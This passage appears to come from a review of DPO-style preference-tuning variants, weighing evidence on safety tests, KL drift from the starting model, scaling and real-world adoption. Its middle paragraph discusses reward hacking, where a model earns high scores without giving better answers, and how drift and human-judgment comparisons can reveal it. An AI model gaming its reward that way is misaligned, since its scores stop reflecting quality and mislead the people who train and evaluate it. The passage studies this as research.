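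Ahrabian and colleagues come closer, since they trained on pairs about safety and tested on Anthropic's prompts. But their reward model gave each answer a single score, which doesn't separate safety from helpfulness. Other results reported for the variants give only partial evidence. ODPO's toxicity test used a small model, and RewardBench's safety questions, on which DPO-PoP had mixed results, test how a model ranks answers rather than what it writes.

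A model's drift from its starting point gives some indirect evidence on reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without giving better answers, because a model that drifts far has more opportunity to do this. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments, the best DPO model had a KL divergence of 55 from the fine-tuned model. The best LN-DPO model's was 26% lower and the best SimPO model's 21% lower, so SimPO drifted less than DPO despite having no reference model. Ahrabian and colleagues still advise LN-DPO over SimPO where drift would be harmful, because nothing in SimPO's loss prevents it. A direct test of reward hacking would compare the score that a method improves with human judgments of the same answers throughout training.

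Few of the methods have been tested on models above 9 billion parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter results include only DPO and SimPO from the first table. Tests of strength-based margins and weights at 70 billion parameters, and of EntroPO at 106 billion, found gains of a point or less when the model answered once.

There is less evidence that people use these variants in practice. Olmo 3's recipe used DPO. TRL has settings for cDPO and rDPO, but that doesn't show that anyone has trained a released model with either.
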